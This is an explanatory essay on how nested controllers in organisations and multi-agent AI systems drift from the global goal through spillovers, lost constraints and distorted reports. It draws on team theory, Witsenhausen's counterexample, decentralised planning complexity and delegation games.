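# Nested controllers that each see part of the outcome: how their goals diverge and what communication prevents it

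## How a tree of controllers works, and an example in which it goes wrong

Most large tasks are too big for one decision-maker, so people run them through a hierarchy. A head office divides the work among divisions, each division divides its part among teams, and the members of a team do the work. Governments and armies run in much the same way, and so does a growing class of software in which one AI agent splits a job among others. Each of these hierarchies is a tree. A single controller, called the root, is at the top. Other controllers answer to it, and so on down to the workers, who act and have nobody beneath them. "Controller" here means anything in the tree that makes decisions, whether a person, an AI agent or an ordinary program. A controller and everything beneath it form a branch.

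Each controller also serves particular people, as a sales team serves its customers and a regional health authority serves its patients. These are usually the people whose results the controller can observe, so it tends to judge its success by those results. A tree built this way can do harm overall even when every controller in it is honest and good at its job.

Tasks travel down the tree and results travel back up. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to keep AI systems on track through long tasks, write the downward half as two equations:

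g = Π(x)

uᵢ = πᵢ(xᵢ, g, mᵢ)

The higher controller observes the state of the whole problem (x) and chooses a subgoal (g). Lower controller i then chooses its action (uᵢ) using the part of the state it can observe (xᵢ), the subgoal, and any messages it receives (mᵢ). This is an idealisation, since in most real trees even the top controller never observes all of x and depends on reports from below.

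*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and points out that a controller can run this loop on its subordinates as well as on the outside world. A delivery company, for example, cannot steer its drivers' vehicles, but it can check what they delivered, decide what to change, and intervene by setting rules and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target. A controller in the middle of a tree runs this loop on its subordinates while the controller above runs one on it.

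### Shares, views and the global outcome

Suppose the tree serves n groups of people. Write sᵢ(a) for what group i gains or loses if the controllers take action a. That amount is the group's share, and the global outcome is the sum of all the shares:

G(a) = s₁(a) + s₂(a) + … + sₙ(a)

A controller c adds up only the shares of the groups that its own branch serves. This partial sum is its view, V(a). A worker's view is a single share. The root's branch is the whole tree, so its view equals G if all the figures reach it.

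Now let the controller switch from one action to another. The change in G has two parts, the change in V and the change in everything outside the branch, R:

ΔG = ΔV + ΔR

If nothing the controller does affects anyone outside its branch, ΔR is zero and ΔV equals ΔG, so the controller serves the whole by pursuing its own view. An effect outside the branch is a spillover (economists would call it an externality). Only spillovers can make V and G rank two actions differently, but they do not always do so. If a branch gains 10 and everyone else loses a total of 3, G still rises by 7. The ranking flips only when ΔR has the opposite sign to ΔV and is larger in magnitude.

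Adding up the shares assumes that a loss of 1 is equally bad whoever bears it. An action that gives one group 10 and takes 3 from each of three others therefore counts as a small improvement, though someone who cared mainly about the worst-off group would reject that action. The sum keeps the arithmetic simple, and most formal work on the problem uses something close to it.

### Four workers and a shortcut

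In a small invented example, a root has two middle controllers, A and B. Controller A has two workers, A1 and A2, and controller B has B1 and B2. Each worker serves one group. Any worker can take a shortcut, say by drawing on a budget that the whole organisation shares. The shortcut changes the outcome for the worker's own group by +4, for the sibling's group by −1, and for each of the two groups in the other branch by −2.

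Worker A1 counts only its own group's gain of 4, so it would go ahead. Controller A subtracts the sibling's loss of 1, gets +3 and approves. Only the root also counts the two losses of 2 in the other branch, which bring the total to −1.

One shortcut does little damage, but all four workers face the same choice. A shortcut gains a worker's own group 4 whatever the others do, so all four take it. Each group then gains 4 from its own worker's shortcut, loses 1 from the sibling's, and loses 2 from each of the two in the other branch. Every group ends up at −1, even though its worker acted only on its behalf, and the total is −4, compared with 0 if nobody had taken a shortcut.

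The middle controllers can't fix this on their own. If A forbids shortcuts while B allows them, A's branch loses 8 and B's gains 6. If both allow them, A's branch loses only 2. If B forbids them, A's branch gains 6 when A allows them. So whatever B does, A serves its own groups better by allowing shortcuts, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma between two controllers that each serve their own groups. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) makes the general point that when agents act for separate principals, the principals' losses can be arbitrarily large even if each principal controls its own agent perfectly.

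Even when the shares add up to G, a controller that tries to raise its own share can lower G. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) shows this with routers in a data network. Two routers each have one packet to send. Each can use a shared link, which has a total cost of x³ when it carries x packets, or a second option of its own, which has a cost of 2x. For a lone packet, the shared link has a cost of 1 and the second option a cost of 2, so both routers choose the link. With two packets on the link, the total cost is 8, but it would have been 4 if both routers had taken their second option.

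Neither router had information about what the other was about to do, but the same problem can arise when that information is available. In the paper's next case, only one router has to choose a route, and it has information about where the other's packet has gone. It can still choose badly because its objective leaves out the other packet. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an empty route has a cost of 3, while the route with the other packet on it has a cost of 1 for a single packet and 2.5 each for two. The router compares 2.5 with 3 and picks the busy route, which lowers its own packet's cost by 0.5 but raises the other packet's cost by 1.5.

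More options can make things worse too. Tumer and Wolpert also describe a traffic puzzle called Braess' paradox, in which six travellers going from one town to another each face a delay of 83 units. After a fast connecting road opens, they settle into routes that delay each of them by 92 units.

Tumer and Wolpert propose a stricter test than "the shares add up". They call a system *factored* when a change in any single agent's behaviour raises that agent's own measure if and only if it raises G. The four workers fail the test, because a shortcut adds 4 to the worker's measure and takes 1 from G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a fuller statement of the same theory, allows an agent to lower other agents' measures by any amount, as long as G does not fall. It also concludes that a smarter agent produces a better G in a factored system. There is no such assurance in a system that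 fails the test, and the four workers lower G further as they get better at finding shortcuts.

### Which controller can see the damage

In a variant of this example, the shortcut still gives the worker's own group +4, but it now gives the sibling's group −5 and the other branch 0.

| Effect of one shortcut by A1 | Costs mostly in the other branch | Costs all in the same branch |
|---|---|---|
| Group of A1 | +4 | +4 |
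| Group of A2 | −1 | −5 |
| Group of B1 | −2 | 0 |
| Group of B2 | −2 | 0 |
| View of worker A1 | +4 | +4 |
| View of controller A | +3 | −1 |
| View of the root (G) | −1 | −1 |

If all four workers take the shortcut, every group again ends at −1 and the total is again −4. But controller A now sees −1 and can stop the worker without any report reaching the root.

For any action, the lowest common ancestor is the lowest controller whose branch contains both the worker who acts and every group the action affects. It is the root when the losses fall in the other branch, and controller A when they stay with the sibling. This controller and every controller above it get the same total, because the action affects nobody outside its branch. A controller below it gets only a partial sum, which can have the wrong sign. So the spillover has to be visible to the lowest common ancestor, unless something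 else brings the loss into a lower controller's sums. For example, a charge of 4 on A's branch for each shortcut would turn A's +3 into −1.

*Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* has a version of this for groups. It divides a system into "subworlds", sets of agents that share one measure, and tests whether a subworld that raises its own measure might lower G. A subworld is similar to a branch. If the shortcut's costs stay inside A's branch, the branch passes this test, but worker A1 alone still fails it.

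Economists have described the same limit in companies. Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, in *Organization Design* (2002), assume that each manager can detect and coordinate interactions only within a limited area, and that only the chief executive can handle company-wide ones. Kellogg Insight's *When Should a Firm Decentralize?* (2008) explains the model with an ice-cream maker that has four jobs: designing chocolate, marketing chocolate, designing vanilla and marketing vanilla. If the firm puts two middle managers over these jobs, it has the same tree as the one above. If it groups the jobs by flavour, the chocolate manager can notice that market trends call for a different chocolate recipe, but nobody below the chief executive connects the two recipes. If it groups them by function, one manager sees both recipes, but neither middle manager connects a recipe to its market. Under either grouping,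 only the chief executive can coordinate chocolate design with vanilla marketing.

Whoever draws the tree decides which spillovers have a common ancestor nearby. The sociologist James D. Thompson thought that sensible organisations make this choice deliberately. According to one proposition from his 1967 book, listed in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organisations try to put jobs that depend on each other in both directions into one local group with some freedom to act. Where the dependence won't fit inside a single group, they try to link the groups into a second-order group, again as local as possible. Thompson was describing organisations that behave rationally, and plenty of real ones presumably don't.

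The root has limited attention, which is the main reason not to send everything to it. In Harris and Raviv's model, coordination takes the chief executive away from other important work, and the best structure depends on how much that lost time is worth, on what middle managers earn and on how likely the various interactions are. Research on federal government adds a second reason. *Optimal fiscal federalism* discusses three models in which local decisions are better than central ones only when spillovers are small enough. In one of them, central decisions respond too weakly to what a project is worth inside each region, so a root that counts every spillover may still misjudge the +4.

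Even a controller that oversees both branches may not be able to tell what caused a loss. Suppose all four workers have taken the first kind of shortcut and each middle controller sends the root a branch total. The root receives −2 and −2. It can tell that something is wrong, but not that A's loss came from what B's workers did. Controller A could truthfully report that its own workers' decisions added 6 and that something outside the branch subtracted 8. To fix the problem, the root needs to know which action affected which group, and a branch total omits that. The two routers raise a further difficulty, because each packet looks harmless on the shared link until the other joins it. A supervisor who checked each choice on the assumption that the other packet would go elsewhere would approve both.

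The same arithmetic applies to benefits as well as harms. Imagine a tool that would take 1 from a worker's own group and give 2 to each group in the other branch. The worker and the middle controller each see −1, so nobody builds the tool, even though the root would see +3. Missed gains like this are probably harder to catch than shortcuts, because no group has lost anything it used to have, so nobody complains. Harris and Raviv's model is largely about such missed gains.

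### Vertical and horizontal misalignment

Chin and colleagues define terms for conflicts between controllers. They call two goals aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if it has no effect. Vertical misalignment is between a controller and the one above it, as when a truck driver steals the truck and its load instead of delivering the goods. Horizontal misalignment is between controllers when neither is above the other. In their example, one manager at a company keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output. Each manager serves a real goal of the company, but the combined result is mostly staff turnover.

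The two managers resemble the four workers much more than the thief does, because they have not abandoned their jobs. Vertical misalignment can occur without a thief, though. Chin and colleagues also apply the term to software whose output does not fit the larger system around it. Their example is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost because one ground software file did not use metric units.

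In the table above, the location of the vertical conflict depends on which branch bears the losses. When they fall in the other branch, worker A1 and controller A agree about the shortcut (+4 and +3). The vertical conflict is one level up, between A (+3) and the root (−1), and there is also a horizontal conflict between A (+3) and B (−4). When the losses stay in the branch, A and the root agree, B has no stake, and the vertical conflict is between A1 and A. Anyone who checked only whether the workers were following their managers' wishes would find fault only with the second tree, although the first is the one that can't be corrected below the root.

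When G is a sum, the total can fall while A's view rises only if some other branch loses, so a vertical conflict between A and the root always comes with a horizontal one. But a horizontal conflict can occur without a vertical one, as when an action adds 5 to A's branch, takes 1 from B's, and so raises the total by 4. Removing every horizontal conflict would mean rejecting such actions.

### Three faults that look alike

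If an auditor finds that A1 took a shortcut and that the total fell, they still don't know what broke, because at least three faults produce this result.

The root may be judging controller A by the wrong share. Giving A more information would not fix this. A can know all about the losses in the other branch, and even report them accurately, and still approve the shortcut because the root rates it on the +3. The hiring and firing managers have this problem if the company scores one on costs and the other on output.

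An instruction may also lose a constraint on its way down. The root tells A to finish by Friday without touching the other branch's budget, A passes on only "finish by Friday", and A1 does that. A1 would have obeyed the full instruction. In Cai and colleagues' notation, the worker received a different g from the one the root chose. Chin and colleagues describe a related mistake in which an assistant salts the food during preparation and the chef, unaware of it, salts it again. They call this an articulation failure, and it would not have happened if each had known what the other meant to do.

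The third possibility is that a report loses or distorts facts on its way up. In the version where the sibling's group loses 5, A is in the right place to act and has the right goal. But if A2 reports the loss as 1, A calculates 4 − 1 = +3 and approves, reaching the same figure as in the first version for a different reason. Thompson expected such reports, and Nickols's list includes the proposition that people who have a choice are tempted to report successes and suppress evidence of failures. Facts can also go missing without anyone hiding them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that cuts routes using data only from people who have its timetable app, which leaves out many elderly passengers. Cai and colleagues worry that a message between language-model agents may omit the evidence that would have overturned a mistaken course, and that news of failures lower down may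 not reach the planner in time for it to change the plan.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better reporting won't help a controller that already knows about the harm and is rated well for ignoring it, and a new rating scheme won't restore a sentence that somebody cut from an instruction. In principle, we can tell the two problems apart by giving the controller the missing fact or constraint without changing its rewards. If it then chooses differently, the fault was in the communication; otherwise, the fault is more likely in the controller's goal.

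Real cases can be mixed. Chin and colleagues imagine a company that pays its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans it at the address. A driver can scan a parcel and keep it. The report is then false, and the bonus gives the driver a reason to falsify it.

A fault can also spread beyond the link where it began. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, puts misread messages and faulty handoffs in one category, and errors and wrong beliefs that spread from agent to agent in another. In a tree, a fault spreads in the same direction as the message. If A drops a constraint, none of the workers below it receive that constraint, and any loss A leaves out of its report is missing from every total above A.

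## Theory I: controllers that share a goal but see different things

In the four-worker example, each worker counted only its own group's result. Suppose instead that every controller wants the highest G but still observes only part of the situation. Any failure must then come from this limited information or from how the controllers handle it.

Economists call such a group a team. The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards, has four ingredients. The state of the world, s, covers every relevant fact that the members don't choose. The information structure specifies what each controller i observes in each state, written ηᵢ(s). A decision rule, δᵢ, turns that observation into an action. The payoff, w, depends on all the actions and on the state, and it is the same for everyone. For a given information structure, the best rules are the ones with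 the highest average payoff across the possible states:

E[w(δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s)), s)]

Someone has to work out these rules in advance for the whole team. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, compare this to an engineer programming a set of computers connected only by limited channels.

The theory can measure the value of a message, as a variant of the shortcut shows. The worker's own group gains 4 and the sibling's group loses 1, as before, but the other branch now loses 8 in total on busy days and nothing on quiet days. Half of all days are busy. The shortcut raises G by 3 on a quiet day and lowers it by 5 on a busy one. A worker who cares about G but can't tell the days apart faces an average change of −1, so the best rule is never to take the shortcut. If the other branch sent one bit each morning, busy or quiet, the worker could take the shortcut only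 on quiet days and add an average of 1.5 per day to G. That 1.5 is the value of the message, which the team can compare with the resources needed to send it.

The worker without the message misses a possible gain but does no damage. Extra information can't lower the payoff of a team that uses the best rules, because its members can ignore it. Neither result is guaranteed once the controllers have different goals.

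### Prices and demands as messages

Groves and Radner work this out for a small economy, which has the same shape as a two-level tree. A resource manager at the top divides a supply of some material among n enterprises. The manager of each enterprise chooses a production technique. If enterprise i receives an amount Kᵢ and uses technique Lᵢ (both numbers), its output is

fᵢ = 2aᵢLᵢ + 2bᵢKᵢ − Lᵢ² − Kᵢ² − 2qLᵢKᵢ

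Here aᵢ and bᵢ describe local conditions that vary randomly, and only the manager of enterprise i observes them. The squared terms give diminishing returns. The last term, with its constant q, makes the best technique depend on how much material arrives. The resource manager observes only the total supply. Everyone wants the highest total output.

Groves and Radner compare four information structures:

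- With no communication, the resource manager splits the supply equally.
- With prices and demands, the resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would buy at that price to maximise its own profit.
- With a complete exchange with the centre, the resource manager tells the enterprises the total supply, and each enterprise sends back both aᵢ and bᵢ.
- With complete communication, everyone knows everything.

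A demand contains less information than a full report, because it is a single number, bᵢ − qaᵢ, and the enterprise manager knows two. Yet Groves and Radner prove that the second structure does exactly as well as the third. That number determines the value of extra material to the enterprise once its manager has adapted the technique, which is all the resource manager needs to know to divide the supply. The remaining detail matters only for choosing the technique, which the enterprise manager does.

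Complete communication is still better, because without it an enterprise manager doesn't know the other enterprises' demands and must choose a technique without being sure how much material will arrive. With a known supply, q² = ½ and n enterprises, price and demand messages achieve n/(n+1) of the gain from complete communication, or 67% with two enterprises, 91% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The other enterprises' demands average out as their number grows, so each manager can predict the enterprise's allotment quite well from its own demand and the total supply. Groves and Radner prove, under fairly general conditions, that the percentage loss shrinks to zero as enterprises are added.

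So in this model partial information does little harm, provided that the managers send the right summary. But the model's assumptions favour summaries, because output is quadratic and conditions in one enterprise reveal nothing about conditions in another. The managers also report truthfully and follow the rules they are given, even though the best techniques do not maximise an enterprise's profit at any price common to all the enterprises. Groves separately worked out payments that would lead self-interested managers to behave this way, and a later section covers them.

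### When an action is also a message

In that economy, no manager's actions change what another manager observes. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with just two controllers, in which one controller's action changes what the other observes. The version described next uses the numbers that researchers have studied most.

1. Chance picks a starting position, x₀, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.
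2. Controller 1 observes x₀ exactly and moves it by u₁, so that the new position is x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The move costs 0.04u₁².
3. Controller 2 observes the new position with some noise added: y = x₁ + v, where v has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Controller 2 guesses the position at no charge, but the team pays the square of its error, (x₁ − u₂)², where u₂ is the guess.

Both controllers want the lowest average total, J = E[k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²], with k = 0.2.

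In Witsenhausen's problem, the equations are linear, the costs are quadratic and the chance elements are Gaussian (bell-shaped). For a single controller that remembers everything it has observed, linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems have a simple solution in which each action is a fixed multiple of the controller's best estimate. Witsenhausen's problem is called a counterexample because its two controllers share a goal but do best with nonlinear rules, contrary to what the single-controller case suggests.

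Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, calculate what various rules cost:

| What controller 1 does | What controller 2 observes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Noisy position | 0.9615 |
| Moves every position to 0 | Noisy position | 1 |
| Follows the best linear rule | Noisy position | 0.96 |
| Moves every position to +4 or −4 | Noisy position | Below 0.3742 |
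| Nothing | Noisy position and x₀ | 0 |

The best linear rule barely improves on doing nothing. The fourth rule, Witsenhausen's, has less than half the loss of the best linear rule. Controller 1 moves every positive starting position to +4 and every negative one to −4. Controller 2 then only has to distinguish two positions, which are eight standard deviations of the noise apart, so it almost never confuses them.

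Say the starting position is 5.2 and the noise is +1.1. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2 observes 6.3, and its best guess of the position is about 6.06. That guess is off by 0.86, which gives a cost of 0.74. Under the two-point rule, controller 1 moves the position down by 1.2 to +4, at a cost of 0.06. Controller 2 then observes 5.1, infers that the position must be +4 and makes no error.

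Controller 1 can pass information to controller 2 only through its move, which changes the position that controller 2 observes. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, describe this as a dual role, since the same action has to steer the system and transmit information. Some of controller 1's moves push the position further from zero. These might well look wasteful to an observer who saw only controller 1's costs, and they make sense only because controller 2 knows the code.

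More levels can give a finer code. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020), in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, simulated a version in which starting positions varied far more and moves were penalized much less. The total penalty was 0.9984 under the best linear rules, 0.4041 under a two-point rule, and 0.1137 under a rule with more levels. But signalling does not always help. With both k and the standard deviation of the starting position set to 1, the total penalty was 0.42 under linear rules and 0.85 under the two-point rule.

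Zhao and colleagues studied the case in which moving is heavily penalized. Their controller 1 moves each position towards zero by one of a few fixed amounts, instead of moving it to a fixed level. They found that when the starting variance is 10 times the noise variance, either this rule or an older step rule beats linear rules, whatever the penalty. More than half a century after Witsenhausen's paper, Zhu and Başar note that nobody has found a formula for the best rules, even for two controllers.

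The obvious remedy is to give the controllers a separate communication channel. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) cites earlier work in which a fast, perfect channel of unlimited capacity makes linear rules optimal again. A limited channel can help less than expected. According to *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010), controllers that use the channel linearly send mostly the rough size of the starting position x₀, which controller 2 can already estimate from its own reading. When x₀ is very uncertain, they still gain a lot by also signalling through the action. A report sent up or down a tree of controllers similarly adds little if it repeats what its recipient could have worked out alone.

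Longer chains are harder because a controller in the middle has to interpret the previous move and also make its own move readable to the next controller. Zhu and Başar studied three controllers in a row, with linear rules for the first two, and found three plans that no small adjustment improves: the first controller does nearly all the correcting, the first two leave nearly everything to the last, or the first two share the work. The quantity being minimized was 0.901 for sharing and 0.958 for each of the other two plans, though a nonlinear plan might do better than all three. Sharing was the best of the three only when the variance of the starting position was between about 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range the best plan changed abruptly, so a modest change in conditions can call for a different division of labour along the whole chain.

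### Passing on what the sender knew

In 1972 the control theorists Y.-C. Ho and K.-C. Chu identified a large class of teams that avoid this problem. Their condition, *partially nested information*, requires that whenever one controller's action affects what another observes, the second also knows everything the first knew when it acted. If a linear-quadratic-Gaussian team meets this condition, its best rules are linear, apart from a possible constant, and the team can find them by solving linear equations.

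If controller 2 has all of controller 1's information and knows its rule, it can calculate controller 1's action and subtract the effect from anything it observes. Controller 2 learns nothing new from the action, so controller 1 gains nothing by changing it to send a signal. Witsenhausen's problem violates this condition because controller 1's action affects y, but controller 2 does not know x₀. In the last row of the table, giving controller 2 x₀ restores the condition. Controller 1 then takes no action, and the cost falls to 0.

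In a tree, this gives a test for which handoffs need to include the sender's evidence. Suppose worker A1 spends from the shared budget and worker B1 sees only the remaining balance. B1 can't tell whether the balance is low because A1 had an emergency or expected a quiet month, and A1 might start timing its spending to help B1 draw the right conclusion. To meet the condition, B1 needs to know whatever A1 knew when it spent. If nothing A1 does changes what B1 sees, the condition requires no message between them. A message might still be worth sending, like the one about busy days, but the team can find its best rules without it.

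The organisations in the first section would rarely pass this test, since their controllers mostly send up totals and conclusions. Kinsler (2024), in *A multi-agent model of hierarchical decision dynamics*, simulated a binary tree of agents that share their judgements about what to do, but not their measurements or actions. Each agent measures a number that describes the world. In forming its judgement, it gives that measurement a weight of 70% and the latest judgements of its superior and two subordinates 10% each. Its action then follows the superior's judgement with a weight of 80%.

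When the world stayed fixed, trees of 16 and 64 agents settled on nearly the right actions, even with noisy measurements. When Kinsler let the agents' actions change the world, the number they were trying to match drifted steadily upwards, and scaling down their responses did little to stop it. Kinsler chose the weights by hand, so better weights might prevent the drift.

### How hard it is to find the best rules

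Outside the partially nested class, finding good rules can be harder than following them. Computer scientists study this problem with the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), in which several controllers share one reward. At each step, each controller makes its own observation and acts, and the actions jointly influence the next state.

A rule in this model must specify an action for every history of observations a controller might have. With two possible observations and two possible actions per step, a controller that acts five times can face 31 different histories, which allows 2³¹ rules, or about two billion. A pair of controllers has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of rules. Optimising the rules one at a time may not find the best pair, because the best rule for one controller depends on the entire rule of the other.

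Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for a limited number of steps in this model is NEXP-complete, even with two controllers. It is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

If the controllers can exchange all their observations at every step, instantly and without penalty, they can plan as one controller with the pooled information. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe showed in the same year that this reduces the problem's complexity to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single controller with partial observation. Such problems are still believed to be intractable in the worst case. If the pooled observations always reveal the full state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

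These are worst-case results, and the structure of a given tree may make coordination much easier. But they show that coordination can be hard to compute even when the controllers share a goal.

Controllers in most real trees can exchange a few short messages but can't communicate freely. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two informed parties who share a reward and exchange bits before someone acts. It measures the difficulty of a situation by CC, the fewest bits needed to reach a chosen payoff.

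Even if one bit is enough, someone has to decide what it should mean. A sender with 100 possible observations can assign a 0 or 1 to each of them in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids searching through all of these. It merges observations that no short conversation could usefully separate, and in polynomial time it finds a way of communicating that comes close to the chosen payoff. The number of bits does not depend on how many observations are possible, but it grows exponentially with CC, so the message is reasonably short if CC is very small. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can in general guarantee perfect decisions with many fewer than 2^CC bits.

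### The price of agreeing on everything

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts the communication needed for a group of people and AI agents to agree. Agreement here means that any two agents expect nearly the same value for any objective. The results use five symbols:

- M is the number of objectives, each scored from 0 to 1.
- N is the number of agents.
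- D is the number of possible states of the world for an objective. If the objectives differ in this, the upper bound uses the largest number.
- ε is the largest difference allowed between two agents' expected scores for the same objective.
- δ is the allowed probability that the group fails to agree.

In the version published in 2026, Nayebi proves an upper bound and a lower bound:

Messages that are always enough: O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

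Bits needed in the worst case: Ω(MN² log(1/ε))

The O and Ω mean the formulas leave out constant factors. The bounds also use different units. A message in the upper bound can be a number with unlimited digits, although Nayebi shows the same bound holds if agents send only something like "high", "medium" or "low".

For the seven controllers in the four-worker example, with the four groups' results as objectives and ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term of the upper bound is about 5 × 10¹¹, while the lower bound is about 650. These numbers aren't forecasts, given the missing constants, but they show how far apart the two bounds are.

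The large powers come from a few assumptions. Nayebi does not assume that the agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is, and the term MN²D covers the messages needed to make those beliefs agree. Every exchange that changes an agent's beliefs rules out some possibilities for at least one agent. Such exchanges can happen at most about ND times per objective, and each may take about N messages if the agents are arranged in a ring. If the agents started with the same beliefs, this term would not be needed.

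The second term starts from Scott Aaronson's older result that any two agents in the group agree after about Ng²/(ε²δ²) messages, where g is the longest route a message has to travel. In a ring, g is about N, so the count grows as N³. For every pair to agree at once, each pair's chance of failure has to shrink to δ/N², which multiplies the count by N⁴. The same step for M objectives adds a factor of M³. In a balanced tree, routes are much shorter and g is close to log N, so the N⁷ becomes roughly N⁵(log N)², which still grows steeply with N.

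The lower bound is also a worst-case result: for some objectives and starting beliefs, no method can use fewer bits. Its N² reflects the number of pairs, and many ordinary objectives need far fewer bits. To agree on a total, for example, the seven controllers can send six reports up the tree and six copies of the answer down. Nayebi proves a larger lower bound, which also grows with D, for a restricted class of methods in which each bit can shift the odds only by a limited factor.

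Most of the assumptions favour the agents. They reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and don't lie, and each knows what the others can distinguish. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes a lot of communication even then, it will be harder in practice, so people should choose a small set of objectives to agree on. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi proves a time bound that grows exponentially with D.

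The assumption that every pair must agree on every objective fits a tree least well, because a tree is partly meant to make such agreement unnecessary. Worker A2 doesn't need to share worker B1's exact estimate of how a shortcut affects B2's group. The lowest common ancestor needs to get the sign of the total right, and its subordinates can disagree about a great deal without affecting that.

Agreement may also not be enough for a good decision. Suppose two controllers each see the toss of a different fair coin and must jointly guess whether the coins match. Each thinks the chance is 50% and knows that the other thinks so too, yet they will guess wrong half the time. If one told the other its result, the other could guess right every time.

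Bedaywi and colleagues prove that this can be much worse than a coin toss. In some situations the two parties agree on the best action from the start, yet their payoff is at most 2^(−CC/2), which is tiny when CC is large. If they keep talking until the agreed action can no longer change, they get a better guarantee, but this can take exponentially more bits than sending everything one party has observed.

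## Theory II: controllers loyal to their own beneficiaries

Unlike the members of a team, most controllers in real trees put their own beneficiaries first. A lawyer, for example, is expected to give a client's interests more weight than those of strangers. This loyalty can make the overall outcome worse even when every controller has full information, and game theory provides ways to measure the loss.

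*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* supplies the basic model, a game in which several principals each hand all their decisions to their own agent and the agents then interact. Each combination of the agents' actions determines one payoff for each agent and a separate one for each principal. A failure can be one of control, where an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences, or of cooperation, where the agents don't work well together. Either can arise from poor alignment (the players want different things) or poor capability (they can't get what they want).

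### Two cars and two passengers

The paper's main example has two self-driving cars with one passenger each. Each car can take the autobahn or the beachfront road. It scores 6 for the autobahn, minus 3 if the other car also takes it, and 2 for the beachfront, minus 2 if the other car also takes it. The passengers have their own tastes, and passenger 1 likes the scenery.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Scores of the cars | Total | Results for the passengers | Total |
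|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6 and 2 | 8 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2 and 6 | 8 | 4 and 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 |

Each car scores more on the autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. So both take the autobahn, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The cars score a total of 6 when they could have scored 8, and the passengers get 5 when they could have had 10.

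Better cooperation between the cars would only half solve this. Perfectly cooperative cars would take different roads, but their total is 8 whichever car gets the autobahn, while the passengers' total is 10 if car 2 gets it and 6 if car 1 does. Better control of car 1 would fully solve the problem in this case. If its designers give it passenger 1's tastes, car 2 still takes the autobahn, car 1 then prefers the beachfront (4 against 2), and the passengers get a total of 10. This works because both passengers have the same favourite outcome, even though their cars are competing for a road.

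### Four measures

The paper defines a measure for each of the four possible weaknesses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its own principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* is how far an agent gets from the worst score available to it towards the best, given what the others are doing.
- *Collective alignment* compares each agent's preferences with the agents' combined welfare, and gives more weight to agents with more at stake. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
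- *Collective capability* is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents close by working together, whether through promises, messages, norms or anything else.

Preferences have no natural units, so the alignment measures need a common scale. For the cars, we can subtract the midpoint of each player's range and divide by the largest figure that remains. In the order of the table, car 1's scores become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and passenger 1's results become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two lists is 4/3, in the third row. That is passenger 1's favourite outcome, and the car rates it below its own midpoint. Taking half this gap from 1 gives an individual alignment of ⅓. The second pair scores 5/6, and the collective alignment between the two cars is ⅓. (The general definition measures distance differently, so that only exactly opposite preferences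 score 0.)

Capability depends on how the cars play. If car 2 is on the autobahn and car 1 tosses a coin to choose its road, car 1 averages 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, so its individual capability is 0.5. If two faultless cars reach a total of 7, halfway between 6 and 8, their collective capability is 0.5. When the cars' total is 7, the passengers' total can still range from 5.5 to 9.125, depending mainly on which car gives way.

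### Perfect control and an almost total loss

The proof that principals can lose nearly everything under perfect control assumes that every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and never makes a mistake. It uses a prisoner's dilemma, which might have these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 holds back | Agent 2 grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds back | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 and 1 |
| Agent 1 grabs | 1 and 0 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

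Grabbing earns an agent's principal an extra 0.01 whatever the other agent does, so both agents grab, and each principal gets 0.01 when each could have got 0.99. The loss is 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs. We can bring it arbitrarily close to 100% by replacing 0.01 with a smaller number, and mutual grabbing remains the only equilibrium.

A principal who inspected their own agent would find nothing wrong, because the agent is loyal and competent, and the principal would get 0 if it alone held back. The two middle controllers in the shortcut example were in the same position, though the loss there was smaller.

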